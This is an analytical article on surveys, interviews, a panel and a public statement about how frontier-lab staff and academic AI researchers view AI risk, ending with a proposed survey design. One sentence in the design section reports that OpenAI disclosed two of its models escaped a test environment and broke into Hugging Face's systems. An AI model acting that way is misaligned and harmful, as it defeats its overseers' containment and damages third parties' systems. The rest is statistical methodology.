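The UCL margins of error in the table assume that everyone outside universities and research organisations worked for a company, because neither team published the size of its industry group. This gives an industry group of 855 for the questions about worries and 980 for the question about training data. Some of those people worked for government, so the true margins are wider. A dash means that the published medians alone are not enough to calculate a margin.

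| Question | Industry | Academia | Gap (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI: extremely good outcome, median | 12.75% | 10% | +2.75 | – |
| ESPAI: on balance good, median | 30% | 25% | +5 | – |
| ESPAI: neutral, median | 20% | 20% | 0 | – |
| ESPAI: on balance bad, median | 15% | 15% | 0 | – |
| ESPAI: extremely bad, median | 5% | 5% | 0 | – |
| ESPAI: human extinction, median | 5% | 5% | 0 | – |
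| UCL: most worried about existential risk | About 3% | About 3% | About 0 | ±1.4 |
| UCL: most worried about hype | 7% | 4% | +3 | ±1.9 |
| UCL: most worried about jobs | 9% | 7% | +2 | ±2.1 |
| UCL: most worried about the environment | 0% | 2% | −2 | ±0.6 |
| UCL: AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 43% | 47% | −4 | ±3.5 |

### The 2023 ESPAI

Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the long-run impact of AI that can do every task. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median answers from industry respondents were higher than those from academic respondents for the two good outcomes and the same for the other three.

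The paper doesn't compare industry and academic respondents on the topics where people most often expect frontier labs to differ. It breaks down forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive by region, time in the field and citation count, but not by employer. It gives only pooled results on the pace of progress and the priority of safety research. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose slower progress and 39% chose faster progress. On safety research, 70% wanted society to give it a higher priority. Industry and academia could differ on any of these questions without the published figures showing it.

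### Why equal medians say little

Most people answer questions about probability with round numbers. Grace and colleagues compare respondents by employer, region and how much they had thought about the subject, and 32 of the 35 medians in their table are multiples of five. When answers bunch like this, a median can stay the same despite a large shift in opinion, then jump after a small one.

Both things happened with the three versions of the extinction question:

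| Version | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI within 100 years | 41% | 5% |
| Extinction caused by AI, no time limit | 47% | 5% |
| Extinction caused by failure to control AI | 51% | 10% |

The share of respondents who gave an answer of at least 10% rose by six percentage points between the first and second versions, while the median stayed the same. Between the second and third versions, the share rose by four points and the median doubled.

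Industry and academic respondents could therefore differ substantially on extinction and still both have a median of 5%. Across the three versions, about 46.5% of respondents gave at least 10%. Suppose that industry made up 18% of respondents, as in the earlier example, that everyone else was an academic, and that the sector medians pool all three versions. Both medians could then be 5% if 31% of industry respondents and just under 50% of academics gave at least 10%, a gap of 19 points. If industry respondents were instead the more likely group to give at least 10%, the gap could be only about four points before their median rose above 5%.

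When they looked at seniority, Grace and colleagues reported a more informative measure than the median: the share of each group that put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. It was 57.8% among all participants, 51.4% among those with at least ten years in their current field, and 48.0% among those with at least 20 years. The first two groups almost certainly had the same median of 5%, which would have hidden the six-point difference between them. The same breakdown for industry and academia, with the number of people in each group, would be much more informative than two equal medians.

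### Why unequal medians can also mislead

The gap between 12.75% and 10% for an extremely good outcome is less precise than it looks. For an even number of answers, the median is the average of the two middle ones. Unless someone in industry answered exactly 12.75%, the two middle answers added up to 25.5%. They might have been 10.5% and 15%, or 12.5% and 13%. People rarely give answers like 10.5% or 13%, so there were probably few industry answers between 10% and 15%, where the median fell.

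Industry's median of 12.75% means that almost exactly half of industry respondents gave a higher figure. Academia's median of 10% means that no more than half of academics gave more than 10%. These medians are consistent with both a very small difference between the groups and a large one. The groups were nearly identical if 48% of academics gave more than 10%, but industry was far more hopeful if only 30% did.

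The uncertainty from chance depends on the size of the industry group, which could plausibly be about 490 or about 65 people. The larger estimate assumes that the team knew every respondent's sector and that 18% were in industry. The smaller assumes that the team used only the 369 respondents whose details it had looked up. With 490 people, the 95% interval for the median runs from about 22 places below the middle answer to 22 places above it when the answers are ranked. Ten percent is a popular answer, so more than 22 industry respondents probably gave it, and the interval would then include academia's median. With 65 people, the interval would be wider. The published medians are therefore compatible with no difference between the sectors, although a test on the individual answers might find one.

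Self-selection could also have produced the gap. Suppose 48% of the industry researchers invited would have put the probability of an extremely good outcome above 10%, and the true industry median was 10%. If those people were 1.1 times as likely to respond as their colleagues, they would make up 50.4% of industry respondents, and the median among respondents would be above 10%. An effect that small would be very hard to rule out when only about one in ten people in the group replied.

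Industry's medians are also higher than academia's for two outcomes and lower for none. This is possible because medians, unlike means, don't have to add up to 100%, and here they total 82.75% for industry and 75% for academia. Each person's five probabilities did have to add up to 100%, so if industry respondents gave more probability to good outcomes on average, they must have given less to neutral or bad ones. Publishing the means would show whether they were less worried about bad outcomes or just less inclined to expect a neutral one.

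### Whether employer explains the gap

Even if the difference in medians is real, working in industry may not be the cause. Among respondents from Asia, the median probability was 15% for an extremely good outcome and 30% for one that is good on balance. Among those from North America, the medians for these outcomes were 10% and 25%, and the medians for all five outcomes matched those of academics. If industry respondents were more likely than academics to come from Asia, region could explain some or all of the gap.

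People who had thought more about the subject also gave a higher median for an extremely good outcome (15%) than those who had thought less (10%). Industry staff may have thought about it more. Grace and colleagues report each characteristic separately, so readers can't compare industry and academic researchers from the same region who had thought about the subject equally.

The table itself is also worth checking, because it seems to conflict with another table in the same appendix. It shows a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome among people who had thought more. But the other table shows that 71% of people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance, which would put their median above 10%.

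The table with the 71% figure is more likely to be wrong. Its percentages imply that about 1,000 people in the two groups it covers gave answers above 10%, but only about 1,030 of the whole sample of 2,704 gave 10% or more. That would leave about 30 among the other 970 respondents, who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought. The table of medians fits the overall results much better, but the conflict is a good reason to recalculate the sector figures from individual answers before relying on them.

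### The UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues invited people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, so their list could include company researchers whose work never appeared at a conference. The list also included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study AI.

The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories, placing some answers in two or three. About 126 answers (3.4%) mentioned existential risk. A team member's article, published by Responsible AI UK, reports that this share "remained consistent between researchers from academia and industry", but doesn't give the percentage for either group or a statistical test.

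That consistency is based on few people. Even if 855 respondents worked in industry, the largest number possible, only about 29 of them raised existential risk. If the industry and academic shares were equal in the sample, the true shares could still differ by up to 1.4 percentage points, which is large compared with a share of 3.4%. Industry researchers could name existential risk about 40% more often than academics do, or about 40% less often.

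The result also depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0% of answers), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. If company researchers tend to write about losing control of AI while academics write about extinction, the existential-risk category alone would miss some of industry's concern. The article mentions the larger group worried about control or alignment, but compares sectors only for the 3% in the existential-risk category.

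This 3% is compatible with the ESPAI medians, though people sometimes treat the two surveys as contradictory. The UCL question measures what comes to mind first, while the ESPAI questions measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The sectors look alike on both measures, which is some evidence that they don't differ enormously about extreme risks, though both measures are crude.

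### Hype, jobs and the environment

The best-supported difference in either survey is that company researchers were more likely than university researchers to name hype as their main worry. Using the rounded percentages, the p-value is about 0.0003 if the industry group had 855 people and about 0.003 if it had 500. With around 50 categories to test, the Holm–Bonferroni correction would require the strongest result to have a p-value below 0.001, so the hype result would pass with 855 people but not with 500.

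The paper itself gives a much smaller p-value for hype, 0.00002. It gives the same value for the environment and for an unrelated comparison of worries about privacy, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Only about 48 answers mentioned the environment, and even if all of them came from universities, the p-value would be no lower than about 0.0001. At least one of the published values is probably a copying error, although the difference on the environment is still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

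The evidence on jobs is weaker. The paper reports no p-value for the two-point gap, and one calculated from the rounded percentages is close to 0.05 even assuming the largest possible industry group. Among 50 categories, a gap of that size could easily occur by chance.

All of these differences concern rare answers. Only 7% of company researchers named hype as their main worry, which does not show that industry as a whole is preoccupied with it. The differences also do not show that nobody in industry cares about the environment, because respondents were asked for one worry, and a person who named jobs may care about the environment too.

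### Attitudes to the public and to training data

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Similar shares in each sector agreed that most people don't understand the potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. The sectors also gave similar answers about AI's effects on different groups in society.

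Among academics, 47% thought that AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to use their work as training data, compared with 43% of industry researchers. The team found no significant difference between the sectors, but a four-point gap would have been just large enough to be significant if the industry group had 980 people. This suggests that the group was smaller, perhaps below about 720, though rounding or a different kind of test could also explain the discrepancy.

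With 720 industry respondents, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about zero to eight percentage points, so the two sectors may hold the same view, or academics may be noticeably more likely to favour explicit permission. Both groups were split nearly in half, so there is much more disagreement within each sector than between them.

### Other surveys

The 2024 ESPAI could show whether industry respondents are still more hopeful than academics, but AI Impacts' announcement of the results combines all 1,580 respondents. If 18% of them worked in industry, a question put to everyone would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about nine percentage points between the two groups. It would therefore be worth publishing the share of each group that gave each outcome at least a 10% chance, though the comparison might miss a small difference.

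Two older surveys had too few respondents to show much about differences between sectors. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median probabilities with sectors combined were 20% for an extremely good outcome and 2% for an extremely bad one. At most about 105 of the 524 respondents worked in industry without also holding an academic post. Comparing them with the roughly 340 who worked only in academia could reliably detect a gap on a yes-or-no question only if it was at least about 16 percentage points. The gap would have to be larger if the question went to only some respondents.

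Changes in medians can exaggerate changes in opinion. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome rose from 2% in the 2019 survey to 5% in the 2023 ESPAI, but opinion may have changed much less than this suggests. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, so the median would have been below 5% if another 8% of respondents had done the same.

In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, 36% of 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. If a quarter of all respondents worked in industry, the survey could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more between the sectors.

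Pew's survey is a poor match for the ESPAI and UCL surveys because its company group can include business executives. Any difference it found between sectors could therefore be partly or wholly a difference between researchers and businesspeople.

### How far the surveys agree

No two of these comparisons used the same question, so none of the differences has been strictly replicated. The ESPAI and UCL results are similar in two respects. Neither shows a clear gap between industry and academia on extreme risks, and in both, industry researchers seem somewhat more relaxed about AI in general. Their median estimates for good outcomes were higher in one survey, and they were more likely to think the public worries too much in the other.

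The evidence for the second pattern is weak. The ESPAI evidence is two medians from a single table, with no group sizes or statistical test. The UCL evidence is one question about the public, and a researcher can think that the public exaggerates the risks while personally taking some of them seriously. Company researchers' greater tendency to name jobs as their main worry, if it is real, also doesn't fit the simple view that industry is optimistic. The differences on hype and the environment come only from the UCL survey.

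Industry respondents worried more than academics about hype, so many of them probably work outside frontier labs. Among people who don't think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who do. AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Frontier labs are trying to build something like it, so relatively few of their staff probably dismiss it. This evidence is only suggestive, because O'Donovan and colleagues don't report beliefs about AGI by sector.

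None of these surveys has published separate results for frontier-lab builders. If a tenth of industry respondents were builders, there would have been roughly 50 in the 2023 ESPAI and up to 85 among those who answered the UCL question about worries. If the teams had identified them, each survey could have estimated their views to within about 11 to 14 points on an evenly split question. Their effect on the pooled industry figure is much harder to detect. If 10% of builders named existential risk as their main worry, three times the rate among other researchers, the figure for industry as a whole would rise only from 3.4% to 4.1%. The UCL survey could not distinguish that rise from no difference, because its margin of error is at least 1.4 points.

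## Other ways to learn what frontier-lab staff think

Researchers, campaigners, journalists and the labs have gathered the views of frontier-lab staff without a general survey of conference authors. Some of their methods can reach people who build AI systems but never publish, though each method has its own selection bias.

### Interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI will take over AI research, and whether that could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one more quickly than the last did. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, defined in the study as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four used to work at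 one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

The team invited 182 people, and about 14% took part. It found seven participants by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and contacting the authors. It found eight more through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations.

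Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The team looked for people who had already worked on the subject or thought about it, so the result can't be used to estimate how many researchers in general would say the same. One doctoral student told the interviewers that most AI researchers probably don't think about the subject at all.

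The nine academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the seven frontier-company researchers, who mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. With groups this small, even a large difference could be due to chance. For example, if six of the frontier-company researchers and three of the academics had held some view, the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.06, Fisher's exact test).

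Counts from interviews also depend on how someone classifies a long conversation. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use. In the body of the paper, 20 people gave a clear answer about what companies would do. Ten expected companies to keep the systems internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on circumstances. Adding all six to the first group gives only 16, so the abstract may use a looser definition. The first author identified the themes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the transcripts into the categories used in the charts.

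Interviews are much better at finding out why people hold their views. A researcher with frontier-lab experience explained that colleagues there had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress proved wrong. More sceptical participants replied that labs have a financial incentive to exaggerate. Some lab staff said that strong believers in rapid progress tend to leave academia for the labs, in which case the two groups might have differed before anyone changed jobs. A questionnaire with fixed answers would probably have missed that explanation, but a later survey could test it by asking lab staff what they believed before they joined.

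The interviews also show that frontier-company researchers don't all think alike. All seven reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself, but one expected the change to be gradual and easy to observe. One clear example is enough to establish that a view exists, but a view's absence from seven interviews is only weak evidence that nobody holds it, since seven randomly chosen researchers would miss a view held by 10% of their colleagues almost half the time.

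### An expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. It sends the same people a new set of forecasting questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes how the institute recruits members and what they predicted in the first three surveys.

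To find frontier-lab staff, the team made two rankings of AI developers, one by the computing power used to train their models and one by their models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. It then looked for named contributors to those models, choosing core contributors where a company identified them. From each ranking, it planned to take ten people at each of the top five developers and six at each of the next ten, for a total of 220 across both rankings, but it found only 209 through public information. It searched separately for technical staff at well-funded AI companies.

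This method can find engineers who are credited in a model's technical report but have no conference papers. It still misses builders whose employers don't name them publicly, and choosing core contributors probably favours senior people.

Frontier-lab staff were also less likely to take part. Employees of the top labs, which the team defined as the ten developers behind the 20 models trained with the most computing power, made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 40% as likely to take part as everyone else. For industry as a whole, 57 of the 1,640 people on the full list took part, or 3.5%, compared with 9.4% of the computer scientists, economists and policy specialists.

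The 2023 ESPAI could show only that industry researchers answered less often than others. LEAP gives more direct evidence that frontier-lab staff also answer less often, although joining a monthly panel is a much bigger commitment than answering one survey. Members receive about $167 for each survey, which takes a median of 44 minutes.

Murphy and colleagues also mention that several members skip questions because they have inside information, so the people who skip a question may be the ones who know most about it. Confidentiality was only a hypothesis about why frontier-lab staff might not answer the ESPAI, but it does stop some of these members from answering.

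In the first three surveys, 339 experts answered at least once, including 76 from industry. Twenty of the 76 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The number who build frontier models could be lower, because Nvidia mainly designs chips and some of the 20 may not build models.

The published results compare computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, but don't separate frontier-lab staff. The differences between the four groups were small and rarely significant, but this is weak evidence about the labs. On a yes-or-no question, a comparison of the 76 industry members with the other 263 experts could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 percentage points or more. If only the 20 industry members at leading companies thought differently, they would have to differ from everyone else by about 70 points to produce a gap that large.

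Readers can easily mistake one of the paper's main findings for a comparison with lab staff. Murphy and colleagues contrast the panel's forecasts with those of "prominent leaders of frontier AI labs", who expect much faster progress. The leaders' forecasts come from public statements by a few executives, whose employees may not share their views. For the panel, the paper reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the survey instead asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

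A panel's main advantage is that it can follow the same people over time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. A change in who responded can't explain that rise. The same comparison for the 20 frontier-lab members could show whether their views were changing, even if they are too few to show what most lab staff think. But this summary, too, reports experts as a single group.

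### Public statements

The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want the US government to back international work on methods and institutions that could control how fast automated AI research advances. They do not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

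A plain-text copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, made on 28 July 2026, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounts for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. Dividing each number by the company's headcount gives a minimum for the share of its employees who support the statement.

The headcounts are uncertain. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, updated in May 2026, puts the company at around 3,000 employees, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates 4,747 in June. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) gives nearly 200,000 for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

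| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Headcount used | Signatures as a share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 3,000 | 18% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 4,747 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 | 7% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 8,000 | 4% |
| Google | 191 | 200,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing by the larger headcount gives a safer minimum, so at least about 11% of Anthropic's staff and 4% of OpenAI's had signed. The Google figure is nearly meaningless, because most of Alphabet's employees have nothing to do with frontier models. None of these figures is the share of model builders who signed, because signatories include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers who train models, and many give no job title. Dividing all the signatures by the number of technical staff would therefore overstate builders' support.

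People who didn't sign may have opposed the statement, but they may also have been on holiday, disliked one sentence, preferred to stay out of politics or never seen it. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, gives a count from days later of 1,324 signatures, roughly 190 more than on 28 July. Treating non-signatories as opponents on 28 July would have been wrong for those additional signatories.

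The wording of a statement and the employer's attitude to it also affect how many staff sign it. In October 2025, campaigners published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind among the signatories. None of them were in their company's leadership.

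Anthropic's count was 89 times higher for *Pacing the Frontier*, but that doesn't mean concern among its staff rose that much in nine months. The newer request was much milder, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it himself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Employees take much less career risk when they sign something their boss has approved. Some may have signed partly to please their employer, so the number of signatures is a firm minimum for public support but a slightly less certain one for private agreement.

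Signatories also disagree with one another, as comments quoted in The Decoder show. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government. We can't tell from the signatures how many share either view, or how soon the signatories expect AI to automate its own development.

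### Polls by the companies

Anthropic has surveyed its own employees several times. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, includes a poll of 18 people about the model's strengths and weaknesses. The blog post *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the finding that one of the 18 thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also contains a section called "Internal model use survey".

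Staff who use an unreleased model every day know things about it that no outsider does, so a company has good reason to ask them. But 18 people can't show what a whole company thinks. If they were a random sample, the true share of staff who agreed with the one in 18 could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 27%. The 18 may also realise that the company will publish their answers alongside the model, which gives them a reason to be careful about what they say.

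In a larger study, published in December, Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how they used Claude. It recruited them in August through internal channels and by contacting people on a range of teams, then interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work and thought it made them 50% more productive. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to it.

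This study reached far more lab staff than a conference-based survey is likely to, because a company can post a message where its engineers will see it. Self-selection is still a problem, because enthusiastic users of Claude may have been more willing to answer a questionnaire about it.

The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, doesn't cover AI risk or when AI will match human abilities. Its closest questions are about how much respondents expect to use Claude in a year, and how much work they expect they could hand over to it by then. Anthropic also asked for respondents' names in the first question. Giving a name may matter little when the subject is debugging, but an employee asked for one before saying whether their employer is endangering the public would have good reason not to answer candidly.

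Anthropic could partly check the productivity answers against its own records, which showed that engineers completed 67% more code changes per day after the company adopted its coding tool. No comparable records exist for opinions about risk, so a survey of them depends much more on people feeling free to answer honestly.

### Press reports

Journalists sometimes speak to employees who would never answer a survey. But these employees aren't a random sample, because journalists choose whom to call and some employees make the first contact themselves. Axios, for example, ends its article on military AI by inviting people who work at AI labs to contact its reporters through Signal, an encrypted messaging service. People with a grievance or an urgent warning seem more likely to do so than those who are content.

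A report based on unnamed employees is evidence that a view exists inside a company, provided the journalist has confirmed where the sources work, but it isn't evidence of how common the view is. Three sources who agree may be close colleagues, and a second article may rely on the same three people. Nobody could check a claim that "many" employees are frightened, but specific factual claims are easier to check later. For example, two unnamed people told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's headcount was 4,500, a figure the company could confirm or correct.

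Some reports describe employees' views secondhand. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* and said they didn't want a pause. His account fits the statement's text and helps interpret it, but it is one outsider's summary of conversations with people he happened to know or meet.

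### A survey that could answer the question

A team surveying the people who build frontier models would first have to define that group. It could include everyone who, on a fixed date, spends at least half their working time training or developing the main models of a named set of labs. The half-time cut-off is debatable, but publishing the definition in advance would stop the team from choosing one to suit the results.

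The most complete list of builders would come from the labs' own staff records. Without those, the team could combine the contributors named in model reports with job titles on professional networking sites. The overlap between two such lists gives an estimate of how many people both have missed:

estimated number of builders = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both

If one list has 600 names, the other has 500, and 300 people are on both, the estimated total is 1,000 builders. The combined lists contain 800 people, so about 200 are missing. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make someone more likely to be on the other. But well-known researchers are probably more likely to be on both lists, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

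Builders are a small part of the AI field, so the team would need to oversample them by inviting a much larger share of them than of other researchers. It might also oversample smaller labs. Suppose one lab has 3,000 builders and another has 500. Inviting 350 from each would give equally precise results for both if they responded at the same rate. To describe all 3,500 builders together, the analyst would give each answer from the larger lab six times the weight of one from the smaller lab, which would reduce the effective sample size by about a third. The best split depends on whether the team cares more about individual labs or about builders as a whole.

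A comparison group of academics and other industry researchers should get the same questions, in the same weeks and for the same payment. The timing matters because events can change opinions. Shortly before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. If a team had surveyed lab staff after that disclosure and academics before it, a difference between their answers might have been due only to the news.

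#### Following up people who don't answer

Even with a perfect list, nonresponse would be a problem. The team could choose a random subset of the people who ignored the survey and try much harder to reach them, with phone calls, larger payments or a shorter questionnaire.

Suppose it invites 1,000 randomly chosen builders and 300 answer, half of whom agree with some statement. It then picks 100 of the other 700 at random and persuades 80 of them to answer, of whom 35% agree. Those 80 stand in for all 700:

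estimated share = (0.3 × 50%) + (0.7 × 35%) = 39.5%

Without the follow-up, the survey would have reported 50%. With it, the margin of error is about 7.5 points, mostly because 80 people represent 700. That is wide for a survey with 380 respondents, but the result depends much less on guesses about the people who didn't respond. Before the follow-up, the share among all 1,000 people invited could have been between 15% and 85%, depending on what the 700 thought. Afterwards, only the views of the 20 people who still refused are unknown, which narrows the range to between 35% and 49%, ignoring sampling error.

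The team should also let people skip a question and cite confidentiality as the reason. It could then report how often each group did this, so readers could judge how much inside knowledge the results missed.

#### Protecting respondents

An independent body, such as a university survey centre, should hold the list of names, collect the answers and store the two separately. The labs should never learn who took part. The centre could publish results only for groups of, say, at least ten people, but it would also have to stop readers from working out the results for smaller groups by subtraction. If it published results for all 120 respondents and for two labs with 60 and 52 of them, anyone could calculate the average answer of the eight people at the third lab. The centre would have to withhold another lab's results as well, or publish combined results for the two smaller labs.

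For the most sensitive questions, respondents could toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals little about any one person. On average half of respondents say yes because of the coin, so the analyst can still estimate the true share:

true share = (2 × share who say yes) − 100%

If 65% say yes, about 30% really hold the view. The protection makes the estimate less precise, so with 400 respondents the margin of error would be about 9 points instead of 4.5. Some people may also not trust or follow the instructions.

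### Finding people through referrals

If the labs won't share their staff lists, a team could start with a few AI developers and ask them to recruit colleagues. Field et al. and Murphy et al. both did something like this. Researchers can use the simplest version, snowball sampling, to find people who aren't on any public list, but not to estimate what share of a population holds a view, because well-connected people are more likely to be recommended.

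Respondent-driven sampling tries to correct for this. Each participant receives a few invitations to pass on and reports how many eligible colleagues they know. The analyst then gives people with many contacts less weight:

estimated share = sum of (answer ÷ number of contacts) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ number of contacts)

Suppose 60 participants know 30 builders each and 70% of them say yes, while 40 participants know ten builders each and 40% say yes. The overall share saying yes is 58% before weighting and 50% after.

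The correction works only if participants count their contacts accurately and invite a random selection of them. Acquaintance must also be mutual, and chains of acquaintances must connect the whole population. Referral chains must be long enough that the choice of initial participants no longer affects the results. Some of these conditions probably don't hold at frontier labs. Members of a safety team may mostly invite one another, and people working on a secret project may have few contacts outside it.

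LEAP asked members to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Field and colleagues also asked for people who might disagree. Both requests sensibly widen the range of views, but they conflict with the assumption that invitations are random. A team has to decide whether to use referrals to find unusual opinions or to estimate how common those opinions are.

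### Cost and company cooperation

The survey of 1,000 builders, with a follow-up of 100, would be affordable. If the team surveyed 1,000 other researchers in the same way and they responded at the same rates, it would collect 600 initial answers and 160 follow-up answers. Paying $170 for each initial answer, about what LEAP pays, and $500 for each follow-up answer would cost $182,000. That is somewhat more than the roughly $138,000 that one critic estimated for the 2023 ESPAI, and it excludes staff time, which intensive follow-up requires a lot of.

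For that money, the survey could reliably detect a gap of about 15 points between builders and other researchers. Doubling the follow-up in both groups would lower this to about 11 points and raise the payments to $262,000. A 30% initial response rate is optimistic, given that LEAP's rate for industry was 3.5%. If far fewer people answered at first, the result would depend almost entirely on the follow-up.

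The companies' cooperation would probably be harder to get than the money. A lab could provide a complete staff list, let people answer during working hours and assure them in writing that giving an opinion breaks no confidentiality rule. These steps would reduce coverage error and nonresponse. But the lab might also insist on removing awkward questions, leave a discontented team off the list or choose a week when morale is high. Staff who hear about the survey from their manager may doubt that it is anonymous, even if the survey centre promises that it is. Labs that expect flattering results may also be the most willing to take part, which would bias any figure for frontier labs as a whole.

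The team could limit these risks by drawing the sample itself, publishing its agreement with each lab and refusing to give any company a veto over questions or results. To measure part of the problem, it could mention the employer's support in a random half of the invitations and send the other half from the survey centre alone. If the two halves gave different answers, the endorsement would be affecting who responded or what they said. With about 190 builders in each half, the test would probably detect only differences of around 14 points or more, and it couldn't detect a fear of the employer that both halves shared.
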